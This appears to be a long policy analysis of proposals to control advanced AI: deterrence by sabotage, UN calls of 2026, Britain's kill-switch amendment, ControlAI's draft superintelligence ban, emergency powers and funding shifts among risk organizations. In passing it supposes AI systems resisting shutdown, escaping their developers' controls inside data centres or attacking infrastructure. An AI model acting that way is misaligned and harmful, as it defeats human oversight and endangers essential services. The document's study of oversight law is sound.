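*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence as an alternative that needs no treaty. They argue that any state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps with strikes on data centres. Each state would then hold back from racing to superintelligence because it knew the attempt would fail. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and combine it with controls on chips and investment in national strength.

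The scheme proposed by Hendrycks and his co-authors has a practical advantage, since states can threaten sabotage without agreeing on definitions or admitting inspectors. But nuclear deterrence depends on an event that everyone can recognize, and progress in AI is gradual and often secret. A government could strike too late, or attack a harmless project because it misread the evidence. By the four-class test, the sabotage is a measure outside ordinary law, and unlike the Protective Actions it would have no public explanation or review. The scheme also relies on the threat of force instead of rules, whereas the draft agreement uses force to support its rules.

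### Governments' responses in autumn 2026

Governments discussed AI at length in the autumn of 2026 but didn't adopt a ban. On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Aguirre's institute described this document as a declaration by 22 countries. The Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries, because two of the signatories were Finnish and one was the president of the European Commission.

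The leaders wrote that AI must remain under human control. They asked companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

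Mandatory testing would be coercive regulation if governments put it into law, but the other proposals are mostly routine reforms. An institution that convened states after a triggering event would resemble the UN Emergency Platform, which negotiators abandoned in 2024, and would have as little power to give orders. The leaders proposed no cap on computing, no limits on research and no penalties. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), so neither of the two countries that would run the draft agreement had signed. That week Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he wanted to broker a global agreement during the United Kingdom's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

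President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's institute. In September he brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). But his administration did intervene at home. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline, and one later returned in a limited form with added safeguards, as Scribner reports. That intervention went further than anything in the Call. Congress was considering several AI proposals, including a permanent ban on superintelligence.

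Some AI companies wanted more coordination than the president did. OpenAI and Anthropic had supported a July request that governments create a joint framework for slowing risky jumps in capability. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI platform Hugging Face briefed the Security Council, and ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that company heads had pleaded with the UN to set controls. The companies asked for common testing standards and better incident disclosure, which would let them continue their work. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published the same day as the briefing, Miotti urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning.

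Secretary-General Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address that week. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged countries to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

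The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where governments already hold producers to account. Those industries operate under licences and inspections, so his comparison supports strict regulation more than prohibition. He cannot impose a framework, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue one with member states.

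## 2025 and 2026: emergency powers over AI in the United Kingdom

In 2025 and 2026, two British existential-risk organizations explicitly asked Westminster for emergency powers over AI. Such powers need the approval of only one parliament, whereas an international agreement needs the consent of governments that distrust each other. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted ministers to be able to give AI companies orders during a crisis. ControlAI wanted ministers to be able to shut down data centres. It also drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, which would let the Home Secretary halt work on an AI system even if its developer had broken no law.

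### What the think tank asked for

Tommy Shaffer Shane proposed no duties for companies when he wrote about AI incidents for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in 2024. His *Preparing for AI security incidents* went much further a year later. The law firm Burges Salmon dates the report to 25 September 2025 in its summary, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, but the centre lists it under 30 September. The later date is almost certainly right, because TIME expected publication on the Tuesday of the Labour Party's annual conference, which fell on 30 September.

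The report contains 34 proposals, which the centre hoped to see in the government's long-delayed AI bill. They follow the model of British biosecurity policy and serve four objectives:

- **Anticipation:** the government obtains information about threats from the most advanced AI, so that it can assess risks and plan for particular scenarios.
- **Prevention:** government and companies manage the threats they already know about, in proportion to the risk.
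- **Preparation:** officials regularly test how the whole of society would respond, with the leading AI companies taking part.
- **Response:** ministers have strong legal powers to make AI companies act fast during an acute incident.

Shaffer Shane found the fourth largely missing. He wrote that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", and he called safeguards that rest on companies' voluntary promises "imperfect and fragile". He told TIME that ministers would have to rely on laws 20 or 50 years old, and might find that their powers had no effect when they needed to act within hours.

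Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives ministers some emergency powers over AI. Emergency regulations can cover private property, so ministers could probably close a British data centre from which an AI system was attacking the electricity grid. The gaps mostly concern preparation and foreign firms. Ministers could not make the data centre's owner install an off switch or practise using it beforehand, because the Act's powers begin only when an emergency is at least imminent. They would also struggle to make a company in California comply.

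The centre asked for crisis powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. These are emergency powers under the four-class test. A duty to report serious incidents, which the centre also wanted, would be coercive regulation, while regular exercises and a national AI security strategy would be routine reform.

The European Union regulates individual models, which American companies and the Trump administration dislike. In making the case for emergency powers, Shaffer Shane accepted that Britain would probably not do the same, and that it would therefore face "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". On this reasoning, emergency powers partly substitute for ordinary regulation, because a government that leaves models unregulated to please an ally or attract investment will face more situations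 in which an emergency order is the only tool left. Schmelzle advised preventing such situations early, and the centre was partly planning for what to do if that failed.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for comprehensive emergency protocols for cases in which people can no longer control an AI system. A forum post, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, supports the centre's approach but says the hardest problem is institutional, beginning with who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency. ControlAI proposed that the minister should decide this for emergencies inside Britain.

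### The kill-switch amendment

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government bill tightens security rules for essential services such as energy and health, and extends them to data centres. Eleven other MPs signed the amendment: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

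The text, in UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would allow regulations that give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers". The minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre makes available to many people or to essential services. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- There is a security or operational failure in a computer network that the bill regulates.
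- The use of an AI system caused or contributed to the failure, whether or not the AI acted on its own.
- The failure carries a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

This trigger is narrower than its supporters implied. In a post quoted in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wrote that the power would also help if the government believed somebody was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. But a company could quietly train such a system without compromising any network, so the first condition would not be met until something went wrong. An AI that escaped its developer's controls inside a regulated data centre might meet it.

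ControlAI also said that the amendment could be the first law to define superintelligence. The wording on superintelligence appears only in a list of subjects for a six-monthly report to Parliament, and the shutdown power does not depend on it.

Within seven days of giving an order, the minister would have to report the reasons to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would have to vote, and the amendment sets no expiry date for an order. By contrast, emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act soon lapse unless both Houses vote for them. The operator could restart only after reporting the incident and taking steps to stop it happening again.

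In normal times, data centre operators would also have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, maintain a secure channel to the minister and rehearse shutdowns regularly, an idea Miotti had put forward in *Taking control*. These duties are coercive regulation, while the order itself is an emergency power.

Under the amendment, an operator who neglected the standing duties would commit an offence, and a minister who suspected such an offence could close the premises or switch off systems directly. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel or change that action, or to award compensation, but the amendment does not mention the court in connection with the original shutdown order. The operator could still seek judicial review of that order, but the judge would consider whether it was lawful and reasonable, and would not normally decide whether it was right.

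The amendment also does not require the minister to weigh the damage a shutdown would do. A large data centre may store hospital records and process bank payments in the same building as the dangerous AI system, so closing it could cause the kind of disruption the power is meant to prevent. A minister could avoid this by switching off only the AI system, if the operator could separate it from the other services.

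The Commons sent the bill to the Lords without Sobel's clause. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron tabled a revised version there, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Their version covers companies that provide AI systems on a substantial scale as well as data centre operators, and sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison for breaking the standing duties. It also renumbers the clause without correcting the cross-references, so the paragraph about going to the High Court refers to the prison sentences instead of the minister's powers. Parliamentary lawyers could fix the mistake in minutes, but it affects an important provision.

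Kidron tabled another amendment that would affect companies much more often. It would require AI products that count as regulated digital services to get approval from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, before they became available in the country. Their makers would have to show that the products could not cross certain "red lines", such as resisting shutdown or helping terrorists attack infrastructure. This would be a licensing system, a form of coercive regulation that does not require an emergency.

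### A life sentence for building superintelligence

ControlAI's second proposal, a bill to ban superintelligence, would apply long before an attack. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers a few minutes in the Commons to argue for a bill. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

Under this procedure, an MP can introduce a bill with only its title and purpose and supply the full text later. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) quotes the purpose of Sobel's bill, which is to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". That purpose matches the opening of ControlAI's May draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The clauses below come from that draft, and Sobel's version may differ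 in detail.

Clause 3 defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralize, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This is a much lower bar than the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity. A hacking system that could get past the police and into government networks might qualify under Clause 3, even if it were useless at everything else.

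Clause 7 makes it a crime to develop superintelligence, or help develop it, intentionally or recklessly. Helping includes any activity designed to materially improve one of four "precursor skills": carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. Good intentions are no defence, so a company that trained a model to break into its clients' computers to find their weaknesses could be committing the main offence.

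Under clause 17, an individual who commits that offence can go to prison for life. British law already sets the same maximum for developing chemical or biological weapons, but those laws concern things with few innocent uses. A company can be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. A company with a turnover of £1 billion could be fined up to £100 million, plus about £137,000 a day. The court must also order the company to forfeit the models, data and computers involved, and would normally have them destroyed.

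Clause 18 applies the same penalties to "precursor accelerants". The term initially covers only automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do a substantial part of the work of designing and training other AI systems without a person approving each main stage. This is an attempt to legally define recursive self-improvement, which the Future of Life Institute left undefined when it demanded a halt in September 2026. The definition helps with ordinary use of a programming assistant, because an engineer who approves the objectives and methods in advance stays within the law. It works less well for a company whose staff approve long lists of AI-generated experiments without reading them.

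Clause 22 treats anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to an offence, including junior staff, as having committed it. To escape conviction, employees must show that they lacked intention, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid taking part. Judges would consider a person's seniority when sentencing. Separate clauses require protection for whistleblowers and a scheme for companies that report their own accidents. The prohibitions also bind the Crown, so they would apply to the armed forces and intelligence agencies as well as to companies.

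All these offences are coercive regulation, however severe, because a court would have to convict before anyone went to prison.

### Inspections, suspensions and emergency directions

The draft gives its enforcement powers to the Home Secretary, who could delegate some of them to a public authority. Clause 25 allows inspectors to enter business premises, copy records, and test any AI system they find there. They can do this where a company already has monitoring duties under the bill, or where the minister has reasonable grounds to suspect certain offences. The draft does not require a judge's warrant. Inspectors can also bar the company from watching the test or keeping its results, presumably because a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass.

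Two clauses then allow the minister to stop work altogether. Anyone who disobeys can face up to two years in prison.

| | Suspension notice (clause 26) | Emergency direction (clause 29) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The proposed Act | The proposed Act |
| Trigger | The minister reasonably believes that someone has broken the Act, is breaking it or is likely to, and that continuing creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence | The minister reasonably believes that a precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary |
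| Duration | Any period the notice specifies | Up to six months, renewable any number of times |
| Review | No statement to Parliament and no specific right of appeal; judicial review | A statement to Parliament at each renewal, but none at the start; no specific right of appeal; judicial review |
| Rights it limits | The recipient's freedom to carry on an activity or use its own equipment | The same, plus any other steps the minister considers necessary and proportionate |
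| Class | Coercive regulation, but close to an emergency power | Emergency power |

Clause 29 is more striking than clause 26 because a company can receive a direction without having broken any law, but it also has more safeguards. The minister must cite evidence, consider whether a milder measure would work, and take account of the effect on lawful business. Clause 26 requires only that the notice give its grounds and identify what must stop.

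Ministers who wanted to keep an AI company's servers switched off for a year would need at least 13 sets of regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, because each set lasts no more than 30 days. Both Houses would have to approve every set. Clause 29 would require one direction, one renewal and one statement, while clause 26 would require only one notice.

A minister would therefore have good reason to avoid clause 29, which has "emergency" in its title, and issue a suspension notice under clause 26 instead. Deliberately improving a precursor skill is already an offence, so a developer whose model was approaching a dangerous level would often be "likely to contravene" the Act, which would allow the minister to issue that notice. Adding clause 29's time limit and statement to clause 26 would remove most of this incentive. Letting recipients appeal quickly to a judge who could consider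 the evidence afresh would improve both clauses.

The draft's definition of manipulation contains one safeguard against political misuse. It excludes cases in which an AI persuades people to express an opinion that human rights law protects. Without that exception, a minister might use clause 29 against a chatbot that was turning voters against the government.

### Military plans and the weaker parliamentary procedure

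Clause 34 would give the government six months to write plans for the arrival of superintelligence or anything close to it. The plans would have to coordinate the armed forces, intelligence services and police, and keep the government and essential services running. Officials would test them at least every six months. Parliament would see a summary, and its Intelligence and Security Committee would see the full version.

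Planning is routine reform, and the clause gives the armed forces no new authority. But the plans must also cover superintelligence built abroad, and the draft does not specify what the armed forces might do about it. Their response could range from guarding a power station, which ordinary law would easily allow, to bombing a foreign data centre, which could fall outside it. A secret plan would let the government decide on such a measure without public debate.

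The draft leaves many details to regulations. Under clause 39, most of these would follow the "negative" procedure, by which regulations stand unless either House votes to reject them. The Commons last did so in 1979. The stronger "affirmative" procedure requires both Houses to vote in favour. The minister could use the negative procedure to specify new resources for monitoring besides computing power, which the bill already covers. More importantly, it would also apply to the precautions that developers must take during training, even though ignoring them would be a crime.

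ControlAI tried to limit the second power, which lets the minister make rules on precautions. Before making these rules, the minister must give Parliament a written assessment that explains the danger, how each precaution would reduce it, and why the rules go no further than necessary. The minister must review the assessment at least every six months. Few British laws require ministers to justify secondary legislation in so much detail.

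Parliament would have to vote on additions to the list of precursor skills. ControlAI evidently intended the same rule for precursor accelerants, but clause 6 refers to the wrong subsection. Read literally, the clause would let a minister ban another kind of research, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, unless Parliament objected. A court might correct such an obvious mistake, but MPs should not have to rely on that.

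### What ministers refused and what they proposed

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September in support of the ban. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that the bill would force the government to confront the threat.

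The government had already declined to support the ban but was "exploring" narrower national security measures, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. On the day of the letter, it also rejected the kill switch. The Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) relays the reason from a BBC report: blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere or if someone abroad developed another. The headline of Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, states more bluntly that those systems would come from the United States anyway.

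Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, sympathized with the decision even though he has warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI and does not consider them remote. According to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), he thinks one country's switch would be largely ineffective without control over the whole infrastructure and the cooperation of AI providers.

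The objection is strong against the hope that a British switch could stop superintelligence, but weaker against the amendment's actual trigger, an AI-related attack or failure affecting British systems. If the AI were running in a British data centre, turning it off there might stop the attack, regardless of what was happening in the United States. The switch would also be useful if an American company wanted to help but British operators could not safely shut down their copies of its model. It would do little against an attacker who had copied the model to servers in several countries.

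Foreign supply raises another problem, discussed in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). British businesses depend heavily on foreign technology, so a government that can switch off a dangerous system still needs something to replace it. A country whose hospitals all used the same American model might hesitate to disconnect it even during an attack.

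After arguing that a domestic power could achieve little, ministers sought one that reached abroad. On 19 October they tabled their own amendment to the cyber bill, to help the government understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Consultation and secondary legislation would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

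This is coercive regulation. It resembles two earlier proposals, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's call for a power to obtain information and the inspections in ControlAI's bill. Neither resemblance proves influence, since any government worried about AI-assisted hacking would want to inspect the systems involved. Inspections under the clause can reveal that a model is dangerous but, unlike the kill switch, would not stop it. Enforcement abroad would depend on how much a foreign company valued its British customers.

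Burnham changed his tone more than his policy. On 30 November he told the committee that questions prime ministers on behalf of the Commons that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which it could improve itself without human direction. The announcement, Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four principles for an international "Manchester Compact" that he hopes to agree during the G20 presidency:

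- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced models, cyber defences and protecting public services. The government still intended to pass the cyber bill, which would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had made the subject urgent, and its speed suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. But Burnham announced neither a ban nor a power to shut down AI systems, and "step in" could refer to action by either a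 company's engineers or ministers.

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. Bills of this kind rarely become law without the government's help, and Parliament had not passed this one by early December.

### Whether powers written in advance restrain ministers

These proposals can be read as reassuring, because Parliament can define a power calmly before a crisis, with a precise trigger and an end date. Ministers who have no suitable power when a crisis comes will improvise, and may rush through a worse law. In November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament enacted the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which allowed the police to hold suspects for up to a week without charge. Its successors remained in force for more than 25 years. An AI-driven attack could unfold within hours, too quickly to pass even a law like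 that, and ministers might act first and look for legal authority afterwards.

War planning gives some support to the reassuring reading, because officials can only plan to give orders that someone has the authority to give. Britain used to keep a War Book, a detailed plan for running the country in wartime, and is now writing a new one. Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that the 1939 version would have been impossible without existing emergency powers and a series of earlier books going back to 1911.

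The same point also supports a more worrying reading, in which planning creates a demand for new powers as well as a use for them. The University of Exeter, where Mason is an honorary fellow, summarizes him as saying that the new book cannot be written without preparing new emergency powers. Officials who rehearse an AI shutdown twice a year will notice every order they would like to give but cannot, and each exercise will make ministers switching off computers seem more ordinary. Cremer and Kemp's history of governments that used danger to entrench their authority is a reason to take this seriously, as is the 1974 Act, which shows how long a "temporary" power can last once renewing it has become a habit.

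Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act is a counterexample, because it has never been used. Ministers may have avoided it partly because they would have to return to Parliament within days. The Coronavirus Act 2020 is a weaker example, because Parliament passed it in a hurry and it gave ministers wide powers. Even so, MPs could vote every six months on whether its temporary provisions should continue, and most of them expired after two years. Clause 29 of ControlAI's bill has the same six-month interval but requires a statement instead of a vote, and the kill-switch amendment provides for a debate. On this evidence, ministers are restrained by having to win a vote to keep using a power, and putting the power into law early is not enough by itself.

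AI also makes it hard to tell when an emergency has ended. Floods and epidemics end, but clause 29 applies when an AI system's skill reaches a dangerous level, and the knowledge of how to build such a system does not disappear. A minister acting in good faith could find every six months that the condition still held, and renew the direction for decades. If the danger is permanent, a licensing law with a regulator and an appeal court would suit it better than an emergency power, which should last only long enough for Parliament to pass that law.

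## How far the recommendations have moved to AI

Most of the licences, bans and shutdown powers that existential-risk organizations have proposed since 2023 concern AI. In 2017 the Global Priorities Project made three recommendations to diplomats, none of them specifically about AI. This contrast is only weak evidence that the field has changed its subject, because the proposals that attract the most attention are a poor sample of all the advice. An organization can publish a widely reported AI plan while its staff continue to brief officials on pandemics. Databases of policy ideas, research papers, organizations' stated priorities and their funding provide fuller evidence, though they point to different sizes and starting dates for the shift.

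### Two databases of policy ideas

In 2022 a small project called Global Catastrophic Risk Policy released a list of 257 policy ideas and another of 338 academic articles and reports published since 2016. Its *Policy ideas database* (2022) collects and categorizes recommendations that people in existential-risk studies had already made. The project wanted major governments to have measures against such risks in place by 2030, according to P2P Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Policy*.

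The share of those 257 ideas that concerned AI would be a useful baseline, but the total is not broken down by hazard, and the full database is available only on request. Users of the companion list of research pointed out missing papers and authors in the wrong order. In *Release of existential risk research database*, the list's compiler, Rumtin Sepasspour, told one user who wanted to select papers for detailed evaluation that the list was too simple for that.

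A separate database covers AI alone. Abi Olvera compiled its 443 ideas between mid-2022 and early 2023 for Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises charities and funders. She focused on policies the United States might adopt within five to ten years. Her largest sources were a survey of people working on AI governance and the general database, and she added ideas from reports, private correspondence and unpublished documents. She did most of this work before the pause letter of March 2023, so the field had hundreds of AI policy ideas before AI became a major political subject.

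The counts of 443 AI ideas and 257 others are not directly comparable. Olvera included ideas with a low or negative expected impact, while the general database was meant for specific, feasible and effective ones. She also kept some duplicates, because the two projects exchanged ideas and the wording or source sometimes differed.

That exchange makes later growth hard to interpret too. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 60 of the original 257 ideas concerned AI and the exchange added 200 more AI ideas. AI's share would rise from 23 to 57 per cent without any organization changing its advice. A count also gives a proposal to hire one adviser the same weight as a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and an idea that appeared once in an appendix the same weight as one that lobbyists took to ministers for years.

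Both projects keep part of their material private. Rethink Priorities' *Submit an Idea to AIPolicyIdeas.com* lets contributors choose who sees an idea. The most restricted setting limits it to the organization's AI governance team and fewer than ten other people. Rethink Priorities also asks users not to discuss the details in mainstream media, citing privacy, public relations and the risk that somebody acts on a bad idea. This caution is understandable for rough drafts, but it means outsiders can judge the organizations only by the recommendations they publish, which are probably milder or better developed than some of those they considered.

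### Research papers

Academic work has changed less than the public campaigns. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched an open catalogue in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk. They used software to group documents with overlapping reference lists, then read samples and discarded groups that used the terms in another sense, such as to describe a patient's illness, which left ten topics.

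Output grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was a major topic, and climate change was a close second. But the topics' shares had stayed fairly similar since 2010, except that governance's share fell steadily, pandemic papers surged in 2020 and a new group of papers on food security appeared from 2015. So the growth in AI research had not displaced research on other hazards, at least until mid-2024.

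The method probably undercounts AI research, since many technical AI safety papers use neither search term. Oddly, it also did not produce a separate group for nuclear war, which scholars have studied for decades. Academics write mainly for each other, so their papers are an imperfect guide to what organizations tell governments.

### The same organizations at two dates

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience listed three priorities on its website in 2024: risk management, AI and biosecurity. Its more recent description of itself gives four examples of extreme risks within its focus:

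- natural or AI-engineered pandemics;
- people handing over more and more important decisions to AI;
- AI-driven threats to democracies;
- major accidents from the use of AI in critical infrastructure.

All four mention AI. The centre adds that nuclear weapons and extreme climate impacts are outside its current focus.

AI was already prominent in the centre's advice in 2021, so the turn is less sharp than it looks. Computing for AI research and monitoring of AI made up 70 per cent of the total cost of the priced recommendations in *Future Proof*, or 79 per cent with the proposed regulator of military software. Biosecurity made up about 4 per cent, not counting a one-off prize. These figures overstate AI's share of the report as a whole, because they exclude recommendations without a price and computing is expensive. The main change is that the centre now presents nearly all its advice in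 terms of AI, which used to be one chapter among several. It still works on biosecurity, and in the last four months of 2025 it published a cost-benefit analysis of DNA screening as well as its plan for AI emergencies.

The Future of Life Institute narrowed its focus more clearly. Its founders in 2014 wanted to protect life from large risks created by several powerful technologies, and it later campaigned on nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. It now calls itself an AI think tank, and its demands of September 2026 all concern AI. But AI was among its concerns from the beginning, and its first large programme, in 2015, awarded grants for AI safety research, mostly with money from Elon Musk.

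The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge has active AI specialists but has not become an AI organization. Its founders named AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change as possible sources of extinction. When the centre published its guide for officials in 2019, Martin Rees gave climate change, ecological threats, synthetic biology and cyber risks as his examples. The centre has also run a project to forecast global risks, model the connections between them and develop policy proposals. Three of its researchers were among the nine who wrote the 2025 literature review.

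The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute partly moved the other way. In its plans for 2019, the institute said AI was its largest focus, "due to both funder interest and an abundance of good opportunities". Four years later it published a report by Sepasspour, *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, on policies that affect several catastrophic risks at once, in fields from foreign affairs to infrastructure and health. Sepasspour asked experts to study these risks together and funders to dedicate support to such work.

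Older bodies outside the field have also taken up AI. The Federation of American Scientists, which does general science policy, has a global risk team. Its 2025 web page *Global Risk* lists nuclear war, pandemics, biological attack and asteroids as dangers the team works on, but leaves out AI. In May 2026 the team published *Converging Risks*, a report on AI and global security.

| Organization | Earlier focus | Later focus | Change |
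|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 2021: extreme risks in general, AI and biosecurity, with most of the priced spending on AI | All four of its example risks mention AI | Narrower, from a base where AI was already large |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014: several powerful technologies, with AI the first major programme | 2026: an AI think tank | Much narrower |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012: AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change | 2025: research across many hazards | Little |
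| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2019: several risks, mainly AI | 2023: a policy report on all hazards | Somewhat broader |
| Federation of American Scientists' global risk team | 2025: nuclear, biological and asteroid risks | 2026: a report on AI and global security | AI added |

These five organizations are not a random sample, and a mission statement can change faster than an organization's work. But only two of the five clearly narrowed their missions, so changes of subject at existing organizations explain only part of the move to AI.

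### New groups and closures

New organizations explain much of the rest of the shift to AI. The Center for AI Safety, founded in 2022, and ControlAI started with AI rather than moving to it from another hazard, and they helped produce several of the most forceful proposals, including SB 1047 and the British kill switch. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to policy in 2024, so it was almost new to governments too. Not all new groups work on AI, however. Guarding Against Pandemics and Global Shield also started in the 2020s.

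The Future of Humanity Institute, one of the main organizations working on existential risk in general, closed in April 2024. Jehn and colleagues list it among the few institutions where many of the field's most prolific authors worked. Its AI governance group had left in 2021 to become a separate organization. The institute had also done a great deal of research on AI, so its closure removed expertise on AI as well as on other hazards.

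Events like that closure and the loss of Guarding Against Pandemics' main backer can increase AI's share of the field's advice, even though neither happened because anyone thought other risks mattered less.

### Money

Funding shifted towards AI before the public campaigns did. Cremer and Kemp added up the grants that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, had recorded by 1 December 2021. The grants came to $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general. AI had received 59 per cent of the total a year before ChatGPT was released.

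Some of those AI grants had nothing to do with existential risk. Open Philanthropy had also given $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. If the AI figure includes that grant, the grant makes up more than a quarter of the total.

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute over $600 million, the largest known gift to an existential-risk organization. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) dates the gift to 2024, but that is the year Politico reported it. The gift came before ChatGPT and the pause letter, so it cannot have been a response to the alarm about AI that followed them. It gave the institute the means to campaign on a large scale once politicians became interested.

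| Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute | About $665 million | 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy's AI grants | $196 million | Up to December 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants | $99 million | Up to December 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks in general | $37 million | Up to December 2021 |
| A grant to help launch Global Shield | $550,000 | One-off |
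| Unofficial diplomacy on catastrophic risk that involves the United States, from all philanthropists | $1–4 million a year | Recent |

The last two figures come from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away and funds work on diplomacy, AI and biosecurity. Buterin's gift was about twice the three Open Philanthropy categories combined and roughly 1,200 times the Global Shield grant. Cryptocurrency prices can fall before a charity sells, so the institute may have had less to spend than the gift's headline value.

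Meanwhile, the MacArthur Foundation, for years a major supporter of nuclear policy work, decided to stop funding it and made a final round of grants. Organizations now have fewer places to apply for funding to work on nuclear war and more for AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's explanation of its 2019 plans suggests that the available funding affects what researchers study, but it does not show that funders told anyone which policies to recommend.

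### Advice on other hazards

One of MacArthur's last grants paid for a project on existential risk at the European Leadership Network, a group of current and former European officials and other leaders that works mainly on military security. The project's handbook, *How to save the world* (Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, 2025), gives AI and other new technologies roughly the same standing as nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats. Treaties address the other three, at least on paper, but no binding global agreement covers AI. No international body is responsible for all four.

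Kinninmont and colleagues want governments to treat these dangers as connected, but they expect competing initiatives because few states will sign what their rivals propose. They also warn that a significant part of the public believes the threats were invented to justify "conspiratorial power grabs". This suspicion makes it harder to win support for even modest reforms on any of them.

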